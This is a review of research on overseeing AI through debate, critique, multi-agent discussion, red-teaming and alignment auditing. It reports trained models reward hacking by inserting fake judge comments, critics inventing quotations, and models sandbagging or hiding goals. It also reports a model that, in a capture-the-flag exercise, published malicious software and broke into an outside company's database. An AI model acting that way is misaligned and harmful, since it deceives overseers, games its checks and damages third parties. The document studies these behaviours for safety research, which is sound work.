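Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight cases, and the three smallest accuracy gains could be chance. Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. In mathematics, however, debate did better partly because consultancy misled judges, who became too ready to agree after hearing the proposer defend its answer. Two of the three mathematics judges did at least as well seeing only the answer as reading a full debate.

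The rebuttals made almost no difference. In the code and logic cases where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without them 94 to 99 per cent of the time. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, so the successful method was closer to a single independent critique than to a debate. A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments said it "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues agreed that their version was not adversarial, and said they wanted to train models on both adversarial and non-adversarial versions.

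They explain the pattern with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must be capable enough to check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them. The gpt-oss judge did not meet the second condition on code. When Elasky and colleagues examined a sample of its correct verdicts, it had checked the answer for itself in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Its critic was also no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. Because the two conditions failed together, and the hardest puzzles went to the most capable models, we cannot tell from the experiment how much each condition matters.

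Even the better judges relied heavily on the critic. On code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (the share of cases it identified) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect the judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, although questions that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too.

Debate also helps more when the judge does poorly alone. On code, Elasky and colleagues found that debate raised macro-F1 by 0.140 over consultancy with Qwen3.5-35B as the judge. The gain fell to 0.033 with the 122B model as judge, because the stronger judge needed less help. It fell to 0.073 when the original judge was given simpler instructions. With both changes, the gain was 0.019, indistinguishable from zero. Anyone planning to use a critic should first test how well the judge does with clear instructions and no critic.

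### Can debate correct a person's mistaken belief?

Human judges often have an opinion before the debate starts. Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could correct it, in five experiments with 507 people in total. They wrote questions about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants in each experiment began with a true general belief about their subject, and the others with a false one.

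Each person chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, and then chose again. The debaters had three turns of at most 100 words. In the consultancy experiment, people could question a single AI adviser, which argued for either the true or the false statement.

| What people did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
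| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then voted as a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then voted with more weight for confident members | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The three increases are statistically significant (p = 0.028 for each), but the small fall under consultancy is not. The people who read a debate started below 50 per cent. If the debate had only made them guess again at random, their score would still have risen to about 50 per cent, so only the remaining 7.6 points are evidence that debate moved them towards the truth. The consultancy group started at about 50 per cent, so guessing again would not have raised its score.

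In another experiment, people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. For example, after reading about American policy on supersonic aircraft, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, almost the same as people who answered the question the debaters had argued about. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that what people learn from a debate helps them answer related questions. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 49 to 67 per cent, so the result could be due to chance.

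Judges who were more confident were right more often. Of everyone who judged a debate alone or before a group discussion, 61 per cent were right, compared with three-quarters of the 28 per cent who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A developer could send the less confident verdicts to other reviewers, although a quarter of the confident ones would still be wrong.

### Juries of people and of models

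The voting results in the table come from a reanalysis in which Carro and colleagues combined the answers of people who had already judged debates. In a separate experiment, groups of two to four people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52 to 63 per cent after they read the debate, though this gain could be due to chance, and was 62 per cent after the discussion. Adding two AI models to the discussion did not significantly improve accuracy either.

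Reading the debates had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The facts were probably already in the training data of many of the larger models, so the debates gave them little new information and could still mislead them.

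To imitate judges with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed models to hold either a true or a false view of the subject. They then formed juries in which one view had a majority of one. Juries of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted correctly 50.5 per cent of the time before the debate and 53.8 per cent after it. Juries of seven copies reached 56.3 per cent. Neither the improvement after the debate nor the difference between the two jury sizes was significant.

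Making three copies discuss the question until they agreed reduced their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. When the discussion didn't have to end in agreement, outnumbered jurors often gave in, and more often when they were right. With three jurors, 26 per cent of those who alone held the right answer abandoned it, while 18 per cent of those who alone held the wrong answer changed to the right one.

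Mixed juries, whose seven jurors came from several model families, behaved differently. Discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, and outnumbered jurors were more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. This fits the theoretical argument that a larger jury cannot correct an error its members share. The result does not show that the mixture of models caused the improvement, because these jurors were also given different personalities. The researchers did not test voting by mixed juries.

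### Trusting the model too much

In ordinary use, a judge often knows what the AI system recommends and has good reason to think the system is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, argue that experiments in which the system is wrong half the time do not reproduce this situation. If a system is right 75 per cent of the time, a person who always defers to it scores 75 per cent, so a method of oversight has to help judges score higher than that.

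In one experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with the help of a version of GPT-4 that got 75 per cent of them right on its own. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always correct. Half had to read its arguments for both possible answers before talking to it freely. This is simpler than a debate, because neither argument is a reply to the other.

Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage. The two findings are compatible because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. If, out of 100 questions, reading the arguments led a person to correct 5 of the model's 25 mistakes but also to reject 5 of its 75 right answers, the total number of correct answers would not change. Reviewers who mainly fear approving a dangerous plan might still accept that trade-off.

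In a second study, people checked GPT-4's long answers by searching the web, and some also received the model's guidance on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more optimistic 2022 experiment, in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and unaided people. On factual questions, people who talked with the model for longer were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the earlier success may therefore have come from people answering what they already knew and trusting the model on everything else. That strategy stops working once the model can correctly answer every question they can.

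### Winning through rhetoric

A dishonest debater could also try to win through style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with detective stories, which have a known culprit. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had most often thought guilty. The human judges read the debate but not the story.

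The researchers wrote one plain debate for each of four stories, then made 64 altered versions in which one side used a rhetorical device: framing the case with an early piece of information (anchoring), arguing at greater length, using logical fallacies, or adopting technical jargon. The side using the device was sometimes the one accusing the culprit and sometimes its opponent, which separates the effect of the device from the effect of being right.

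Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. A side that would otherwise win half the time would win about 59 per cent of the time if it used a device, and about 41 per cent if its opponent used one.

The estimates for the separate devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for greater length. None was statistically significant alone, so the experiment is evidence that rhetoric has an effect in general, but it doesn't show which devices work. Liu and colleagues had also screened the altered debates using six AI models as judges. They kept a version only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the side using the device and none changed the other way, and they rewrote the versions that failed. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes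 from rhetoric selected for its influence, and ordinary arguments might have less effect. Training a debater to win would involve similar selection, with many more attempts.

The 88 people who correctly named the side using a device chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others. But people answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have looked for faults in the side they had already rejected. The difference therefore does not establish that warning judges would protect them.

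Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 per cent when that accuser spoke second. The difference could come from an advantage to speaking first or from two of the mysteries being easier, because the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. An experimenter could separate these explanations by running each story in both orders.

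Of the 242 people who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists that direct judges to the evidence behind each argument. Their experiment shows that rhetoric can distort debate, but it had no condition without a debate, so it doesn't show whether people would do better with some other kind of help.

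### What debaters learn when they train to win

The debaters in the experiments by Elasky, Carro and Liu followed instructions but were not trained on the judges' verdicts. Such training could make debaters more honest or better at exploiting the judge. In 2024, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained language models by having them debate copies of themselves about hidden passages, and the judges became more accurate.

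Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested training with a judge that could see the whole problem. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means learning to earn that reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In ordinary training, the judge reads a solution and votes on it eight times, and the solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour. In debate training, the same model also plays a critic, which writes a short objection before the judge votes. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

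Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy began to fall. It had learned to insert fake comments attributed to the judge or the critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60 per cent of the way through, almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver did not learn to insert fake comments, and its accuracy stayed close to its peak.

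That peak was only slightly higher with debate, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6 per cent without it. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The stability matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and so when to stop training. Some of the stability may come from slower learning, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate of the ordinary runs and only about half of each batch of training data to train the solver.

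The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to hack the judge unless something restricts them. The researchers had told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but later it rarely conceded, because it was rewarded when the solver lost.

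The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question, and it easily swayed the judge. Allowing the solver one rebuttal made the judge more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy, although the solver also began writing in capitals and accusing the critic. A rebuttal brought no benefit with the normal judge.

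This qualifies the finding by Elasky and colleagues that rebuttals are unnecessary. Their critics had not been trained to win, and when they erred, they usually approved a wrong answer and seldom invented an objection. Rebuttals are more useful against a critic that bluffs. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes another case of bluffing, an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The DeepMind researchers point out that Wells and colleagues used easier problems and restricted the model's reasoning, which may explain part of the difference.

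When the DeepMind researchers used the answer key to reward a critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to sway. A critic of an alignment proposal could therefore recognise a bad plan and still lose the debate about it.

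### From answer keys to alignment proposals

In all these experiments, the researchers could score the judges only because they had an answer key, such as a set of tests for a program or the solution to a mystery. Nobody has an answer key for a proposal to align a system that does not exist yet.

Errors in the answer key can make debate look worse than it is. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, judges appeared to approve 90 per cent of the wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30 per cent when they saw the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues traced this to errors in the benchmark. For one task, the instructions implied a list of ten dates but the test accepted only nine, so the debaters and the judge agreed on a sensible answer that the test rejected. An AI-assisted review found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. Experts' verdicts on alignment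 proposals would probably be a less reliable answer key, since the judges of the AI-Plans contest could not agree on which critiques were good.

A correct verdict can also rest on a bad argument. In a trial debate on a mathematics problem, the proposer reached the right number by assuming a crucial step, and the critic accepted the step without checking it. That debate counts as a success when scored against an answer key, but a review of an alignment proposal has to catch such flaws.

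The scores are also a poor measure of what share of a plan's flaws debate detects. The judge gives a single verdict, so if a plan has six flaws and the debaters discuss only one, a judge who rejects the plan still gets full marks. Its proposers could fix that flaw and resubmit the plan with the other five. Experimenters would need to plant known flaws in plans to measure how many debate misses.

The critics who helped most gave the judge something to check, such as an input that made a program fail or a grid that broke the proposed rule. A judge can check parts of an alignment proposal in the same way, as with the monitor whose test programs also appeared in its training data. But a judge has no such check for the claim that a much more capable model will keep the goals it learned in training, and none of these experiments shows that a judge would recognise the better argument about it.

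## Should critics work alone or argue with one another?

The members of a panel write their reviews separately, but they could also read and discuss one another's comments before they report. When AI models do this, most researchers call it "multi-agent debate". "Multi-agent discussion" is a better description, because the models usually work together to improve a shared answer and have no weaker judge to persuade.

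Discussion could improve a review in two ways. A reviewer who understands a passage can point out that a colleague's objection rests on a misreading, which removes a false alarm. Reviewers can also combine partial findings. Suppose one notices that a proposal tests its monitor on programs from a public collection, and another notices that the developers trained the monitor on the same collection. They would have to put these facts together to see that the monitor may have been tested on programs it saw in training.

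When reviewers argue, they may start to copy one another. A reviewer who alone sees a real flaw may give way to the others, and the flaw then disappears from the review. Agreement also becomes weaker evidence, because one reviewer may simply have persuaded the other.

### Reviewing code with and without discussion

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) compared the two arrangements on 100 real sets of proposed software changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all the reviewers. In the discussion condition, a critic examined the reviewer's report, and the two exchanged comments until they agreed. A different AI model then compared each review with human reviewers' comments on the same code. The score, F1, is high only if a review contains most of the human comments and little else.

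| Arrangement | F1 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.503 |
| Three independent reviewers, and a fourth model that combines their reports | 0.501 |
| Reviewer and critic in discussion | 0.457 |
| Reviewer and critic in discussion, with a rule about evidence | 0.533 |

Plain discussion came last. In one case, the reviewer listed a real bug and a few tentative concerns, and the critic agreed with all of them and added another speculative one. The judging model marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In another case, the reviewer approved the code and the critic raised a real bug. The reviewer answered confidently without citing any code, the critic backed down, and the final review left out the bug.

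Qiu and Gill then changed the instructions. A critic who disagreed had to either cite code that contradicted the reviewer or say that the objection was only a concern. If it was a concern, the reviewer had to find code that confirmed the bug or ruled it out. This raised the score from the lowest in the table to the highest. But they wrote the rule after studying failures on this benchmark and tested it on the same 100 cases, so it may do worse elsewhere. The scoring also penalises a reviewer for finding a real bug that the human reviewers missed.

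Discussion worked better than independent review when the aim was to write correct programs. With a reviewer and critic in discussion, the programming model solved 87 per cent of 105 problems, compared with 75 per cent with two independent reviewers. But the model could revise its program repeatedly with discussion and only once with independent reviewers, so some of the gain may come from the extra revisions.

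Discussion may also make comments more specific. D'Arcy, in *Large Language Models for Automatic Peer Review and Revision in Scientific Documents*, found that feedback on papers was better and more specific when several copies of a model discussed it. *Can LLMs Perform Technical Comprehension of Computer Architecture Papers?* (2026) reports that 60 per cent of comments from a single GPT-4 model were generic, compared with 29 per cent from a system called MARG. But MARG also gave each model a different part of the paper, and in the grant-review experiment described earlier, reading in parts helped even without discussion.

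### What authors thought of the reports

Havranek and Irsova (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, tested two multi-agent tools they had built, mad-research and paper-workshop. They expected both to beat a single pass by a frontier model. For 44 meta-analyses in economics (studies that combine the results of earlier studies), the researchers who wrote each paper ranked three AI reports by how useful they were for improving it. Havranek and Irsova registered their plan in advance, concealed which system had written which report, and held all the reports to a common length and template.

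On average, the authors ranked the single pass 0.66 places above mad-research (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95), although paper-workshop used about thirty times as many tokens. If every author ranked all three reports without ties, the average ranks were about 1.59 for the single pass, 2.16 for paper-workshop and 2.25 for mad-research.

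Gemini, the only AI judge whose model family had written none of the reports, would have given a different answer and put paper-workshop first. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always placed the journal's real referee report last, while authors who remembered that report usually placed it first and never last. Developers who relied on such judges to choose a review system could therefore pay for the more expensive tool and get feedback that authors find less useful.

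The experiment measured perceived usefulness, not the number of flaws each report identified. An author might prefer a report with manageable suggestions to one that exposes a fatal mistake. Because the reports were the same length, authors couldn't favour one for being longer, but a tool that found more problems may not have had room to list them. The experiment compared discussion with a single pass, so it doesn't show how discussion compares with a panel of independent reviewers.

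### Discussion against a simple vote

Researchers have made that comparison mostly on questions with one right answer, where several models can answer separately and then vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, had five copies of a small model answer each question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after the discussion. These are the average accuracies over seven benchmarks when every copy could see all the others' answers:

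| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five models, vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Five models, vote after two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five models, vote after five rounds of discussion | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote on the first answers was more accurate than discussion and took less computation, since the discussion began with those same answers and then needed more. Discussion did better in some cases. On medical questions, when the researchers gave the agents different roles such as doctor and psychologist, two rounds of discussion reached 84.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.4 per cent for the vote.

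Discussion does no better than voting when both get the same amount of computation. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) used 23 small models to compare three agents discussing for three rounds with a vote over nine independent answers. The two methods were indistinguishable on three tasks, and the vote was 2.3 points ahead on the fourth. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared discussion and voting at 980 combinations of settings. Voting matched or beat discussion at 93 per cent of these, and discussion was significantly ahead at 0.5 per cent.

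*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five published discussion methods with four models on nine benchmarks. Voting generally did better for a similar number of tokens. Even compared with a single model told to think step by step, each discussion method did better in at most a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The methods looked good in earlier work partly because researchers often compared them with a model that simply stated an answer.

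Some results are more favorable to discussion. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that discussion did slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses that cancelled out. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that plain discussion beat a single model on most datasets, and that cooperative versions did better than adversarial ones. But a single answer is a weaker baseline than a vote and takes much less compute.

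### Why discussion may add little on average

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model of how agents influence one another. Picture an agent's belief as an urn with three white balls for the right answer and two black balls for a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so it is right 60 per cent of the time. It then hears the answer of a similar agent, which is also right 60 per cent of the time, and adds a ball of the matching colour. The share of white balls rises to 4/6 with probability 0.6 or falls to 3/6 with probability 0.4. On average it is

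0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6,

exactly what it was before. Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale: the value can move up or down, but its expected next value is always the present one. Voting, by contrast, does improve accuracy. If five agents are each right 60 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 68 per cent of the time. Once they have influenced one another, their errors are correlated and a vote gains less.

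In this model, agents count their peers' answers and ignore the reasons. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round. It should have risen if good arguments persuaded agents more often than bad ones.

Agents can change their answers even when nobody offers new evidence, as a transcript published by Zhang and colleagues shows. Three agents had to name the feeling of someone having fun. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading one another's answers, all three switched, which made "laughter" the majority answer. Zhang and colleagues also found that the discussion methods that corrected the most wrong answers tended to overturn many right ones. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that accuracy can fall when agents cannot resist persuasive but mistaken reasoning.

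Reading peers' answers also leaves an agent with a fixed token budget fewer tokens for its own reasoning. *Think More or Read More?* found that the advantage of voting was largest when budgets were tight and almost vanished when they were loose. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents running on three different models scored 66.7, 65.3 and 47.7 per cent on a set of hard questions when they corrected their own answers in isolation. When they discussed their answers, they scored 60.7, 62.0 and 45.0 per cent and used more than twice as many tokens.

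These results apply only partly to reviews of alignment proposals, because a panel can pool its criticisms instead of voting on them. If a reviewer withdraws a correct objection during discussion, the panel loses a criticism that pooling would have kept. But discussion can also remove false alarms that someone would otherwise have to sort out, and benchmark scores don't measure that benefit.

### When exchange is more useful

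Agents benefit more from discussion when they have different knowledge. Zhang and colleagues tested the simplest discussion method by having each agent use GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1-70B at random. Average accuracy was 76.7 per cent, compared with 74.3 and 69.9 per cent when all the agents used the same model. They did not compare this with a vote among the same mixture of models, so the gain may come from the mixture rather than the discussion. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* gives more direct evidence. When the first-round majority was wrong, mixed teams overturned it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for teams of identical models.

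Most of these corrections came in the first exchange. Elasky and colleagues had also found that most of the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message. If reviewers do confer, one round may be enough.

Arguing with one another also helps critics more when it produces something to check, which is why the evidence rule improved Qiu and Gill's reviews. One of the five methods Zhang and colleagues tested clearly beat step-by-step reasoning on a programming benchmark because its agents could run the programs and see the results.

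### Separate critiques, then a reply, then a judge

A mixed design would try to keep the benefits of both arrangements. Several reviewers write critiques without seeing one another's, and somebody collects the criticisms. The proposal's author answers each one. A judge then reads each criticism and its reply and decides whether the flaw is real, a false alarm or unresolved.

| Step | Error it should remove | State of the evidence |
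|---|---|---|
| Separate critiques | Flaws that a single reviewer would miss, and objections lost because reviewers copy one another | Partly tested: several AI reviewers covered more of the human reviewers' criticisms than one did |
| Author's reply | False alarms that come from misreading the proposal | Conjecture |
| Judge | Unsupported criticisms, and unsupported replies to real ones | Partly tested on problems with known answers |

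The author can easily correct misreadings. When an AI reviewer overlooked the correction in the air-pollution study mentioned earlier, the study's author could have pointed to the equation. But authors also want their proposals to survive review, and a confident reply can hide a real flaw, as it did in Qiu and Gill's code review. A rule like theirs would help here too, by letting the criticism stand unless the author cites the passage, data or assumption that answers it.

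In the earlier example, five reviewers find 17 of a proposal's 20 flaws and raise 20 false alarms. Suppose the replies lead the judge to dismiss 15 of the false alarms, but also 2 of the real flaws. The share of the remaining criticisms that are real rises from 46 to 75 per cent, while the detection rate falls from 85 to 75 per cent. If either of the lost flaws could cause a catastrophe, that risk outweighs the time saved. Keeping the dismissed criticisms on record would at least let a second judge reconsider them.

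The judge may also start with a mistaken opinion. When Carro and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge, debate tended to help if the model began with a correct view and to hurt if it began with a wrong one. The two effects cancelled out in the judge's average accuracy, so a developer who checked only that figure would have seen neither.

*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a similar sequence for finding defects in software and technical standards. Some AI agents propose candidate defects, others are told to refute them, and a critic from a different model family examines the survivors. A security flaw must then pass a practical test to be accepted. The reported campaigns led to four entries in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities and several accepted corrections, so the approach can find real defects. However, the author distilled the final procedure from the campaigns afterwards,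 and we cannot determine from a field report which steps were necessary.

None of these studies reviewed alignment proposals, and none compared independent critique, debate and red-teaming on the same plans. A fair comparison would give each method the same budget and the same proposals with planted flaws. It would count the real flaws that reviewers never noticed as well as those they raised and then withdrew.

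## What can red-teaming find that reading a proposal cannot?

Critics and debaters work mainly from a proposal's text. Red-teamers build the method it describes, or a small version of it, and try to make it fail. This can expose implementation mistakes and behaviour that nobody predicted. It also shows how often a failure happens, which a reader can only guess.

### From a plan to a test

In the earlier debate example, Bob could only dispute the existing test results for the monitor, which supposedly catches 90 per cent of new sabotage attempts. A red team would train the monitor as the proposal describes, write new sabotaged programs and count how many it misses.

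The team has to decide in advance what counts as failure. If the monitor misses well over 10 per cent of the new programs, the claim is false. A single miss may be enough to reject the plan if the missed program would have given the agent control of the company's servers. The team also needs a limit on false alarms. Without such criteria, developers can dismiss an awkward result as unrealistic, and attackers can call any odd behaviour a failure.

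A red team can start its search with inputs, such as sabotage written in an unusual programming language. It can also change the setting, for example by giving the agent a task it cannot complete honestly. Or it can train an agent to commit sabotage and see whether the monitor catches it.

Anthropic red-teamed its "constitutional classifiers", filters meant to stop people from getting dangerous help from a model. The filters would fail the test if anyone found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats them across many requests. According to Anthropic, experts attacked a prototype for more than 3,000 hours without finding one.

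In ARC's game on paper, the breaker only has to describe a possible case in which the plan fails, so the objection can cover systems that nobody has built. A red team has to produce the failure. Even then, people may argue about the cause, since the small version it tested might have a bug that the full method would not share. A plan that passes the tests may also still rest on a wrong argument.

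### Auditing games

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) defines an alignment audit as a systematic investigation of a model's tendencies, including hidden goals. Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4 this way before releasing it. Neither an audit like this nor an ordinary review of a proposal can show what share of the flaws it found. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and another team, not told what the flaw is, tries to find it.

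In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early game in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The model had been trained to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and then to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The game included no sound models designed to look suspicious, so it gave little information about false alarms.

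*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included such models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless they received a password. The password let the researchers confirm that these two models had the ability they were hiding. The other three did their best on the tests but could have harmless quirks meant to arouse suspicion.

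The auditors, or blue team, first had 160 person-hours to question the models, read their answers and examine their internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each model.

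Training on a single correct demonstration of a test task restored the sandbaggers' full performance on that task. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues still recommend that developers use such training, because it can remove sandbagging they cannot detect.

Anthropic's own auditors did better against less careful opponents. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with three versions of a Claude model trained to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it, and two benign versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who normally takes part in the company's audits then had two hours to examine the results and identified all five models correctly,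 which random guessing would achieve one time in 32. The automated agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

### Fifty-six flawed models

Human auditors are scarce, and they cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which let them run each audit many times. They trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two ways of instilling each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it, for a total of 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

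The agent could always hold ordinary conversations with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It investigated each model 16 times per condition and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses named the behaviour.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI that writes many varied prompts (best of three versions) | 58.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
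| A change to the model's internal activity, meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Even the 58 per cent figure overstates the agent's performance, since a developer would not know which of the ten guesses was right. The best tools only prompted the model and did not need access to its internal activity. Tools that used the internals helped the agent with some kinds of model and hindered it with others.

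Auditors often had the evidence but failed to use it. Petri's summaries accurately described a model that became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agents reading them mistook this for flattery. In Taylor and colleagues' game, measurements of internal activity correctly pointed to one of the sandbaggers, but the blue team did not trust them enough to act on them. Treutlein and colleagues' automated agent usually flagged sabotage in individual conversations, but left it out of the overall summary for two of the saboteurs. These mistakes were in interpreting and reporting the results, so better tests alone would not have fixed them.

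### Planted and natural flaws

If auditors miss a planted flaw, they would probably miss a natural one that is equally well hidden. Finding the planted flaw is weaker evidence that they would find a natural one, and the same is true of errors planted in a paper.

*AuditBench* shows that the agent's success depends heavily on how a flaw was trained into the model. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder training against confessing. It succeeded only 22.2 per cent of the time on models that had learned the same 14 behaviours from example conversations and had the stronger training. Nobody knows which group, if either, resembles a model that develops a flaw by accident.

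Planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise naturally, because narrow training changes only a small part of a model's internal representations. They can also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues' models learned to underperform directly, whereas a model that plans its deception might reveal the plan in its written reasoning. But such a model might also adapt to the auditors' methods. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it could detect planted deception from a model's internal activity, but left open whether the method would work on deception that arose naturally.

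Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the original model's quirks, which complicates scoring because an agent that reports one of them is not necessarily wrong.

### What no failures in 1,000 trials means

Suppose a red team runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the probability is 37 per cent, so the team could easily see no failures by luck. For 0.3 per cent, it is about 5 per cent, and for higher rates it is lower still. Statisticians therefore call 0.3 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound. For *n* trials, the bound is the solution of

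(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or approximately *p* = 3/*n*.

An upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate may not be reassuring enough. At that rate, a system that handles a million requests a day would fail 3,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the team would need about three million trials without a failure.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If an audit of 2,100 conversations, the size of Treutlein and colleagues', found no failures, the bound would be about 0.14 per cent. But if conversations that began with the same instruction always had the same outcome, there would be only 700 independent trials, and the bound would be 0.43 per cent. The 3,000 hours of attacks on Anthropic's filters give no such bound, because hours of searching are not independent trials.

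The bound also holds only if the people or models checking the results notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound for 1,000 trials doubles to about 0.6 per cent. However many trials the team runs, the bound applies only to the kinds of situation it sampled.

### What Anthropic's audits missed

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained access to outside companies' systems without permission. All four happened during "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must obtain secret information from a target computer. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, so someone who read only the instructions would not have known that a configuration error had left the connection open.

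Anthropic considered the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model published malicious software in a public repository, where 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Anthropic had already seen milder forms of recklessness and biased reasoning in its models, but its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment this severe.

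In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Later experiments cast doubt on that explanation. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about only 1 per cent. The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge that the internet was real, but it became more likely to stop only when they told it so unambiguously.

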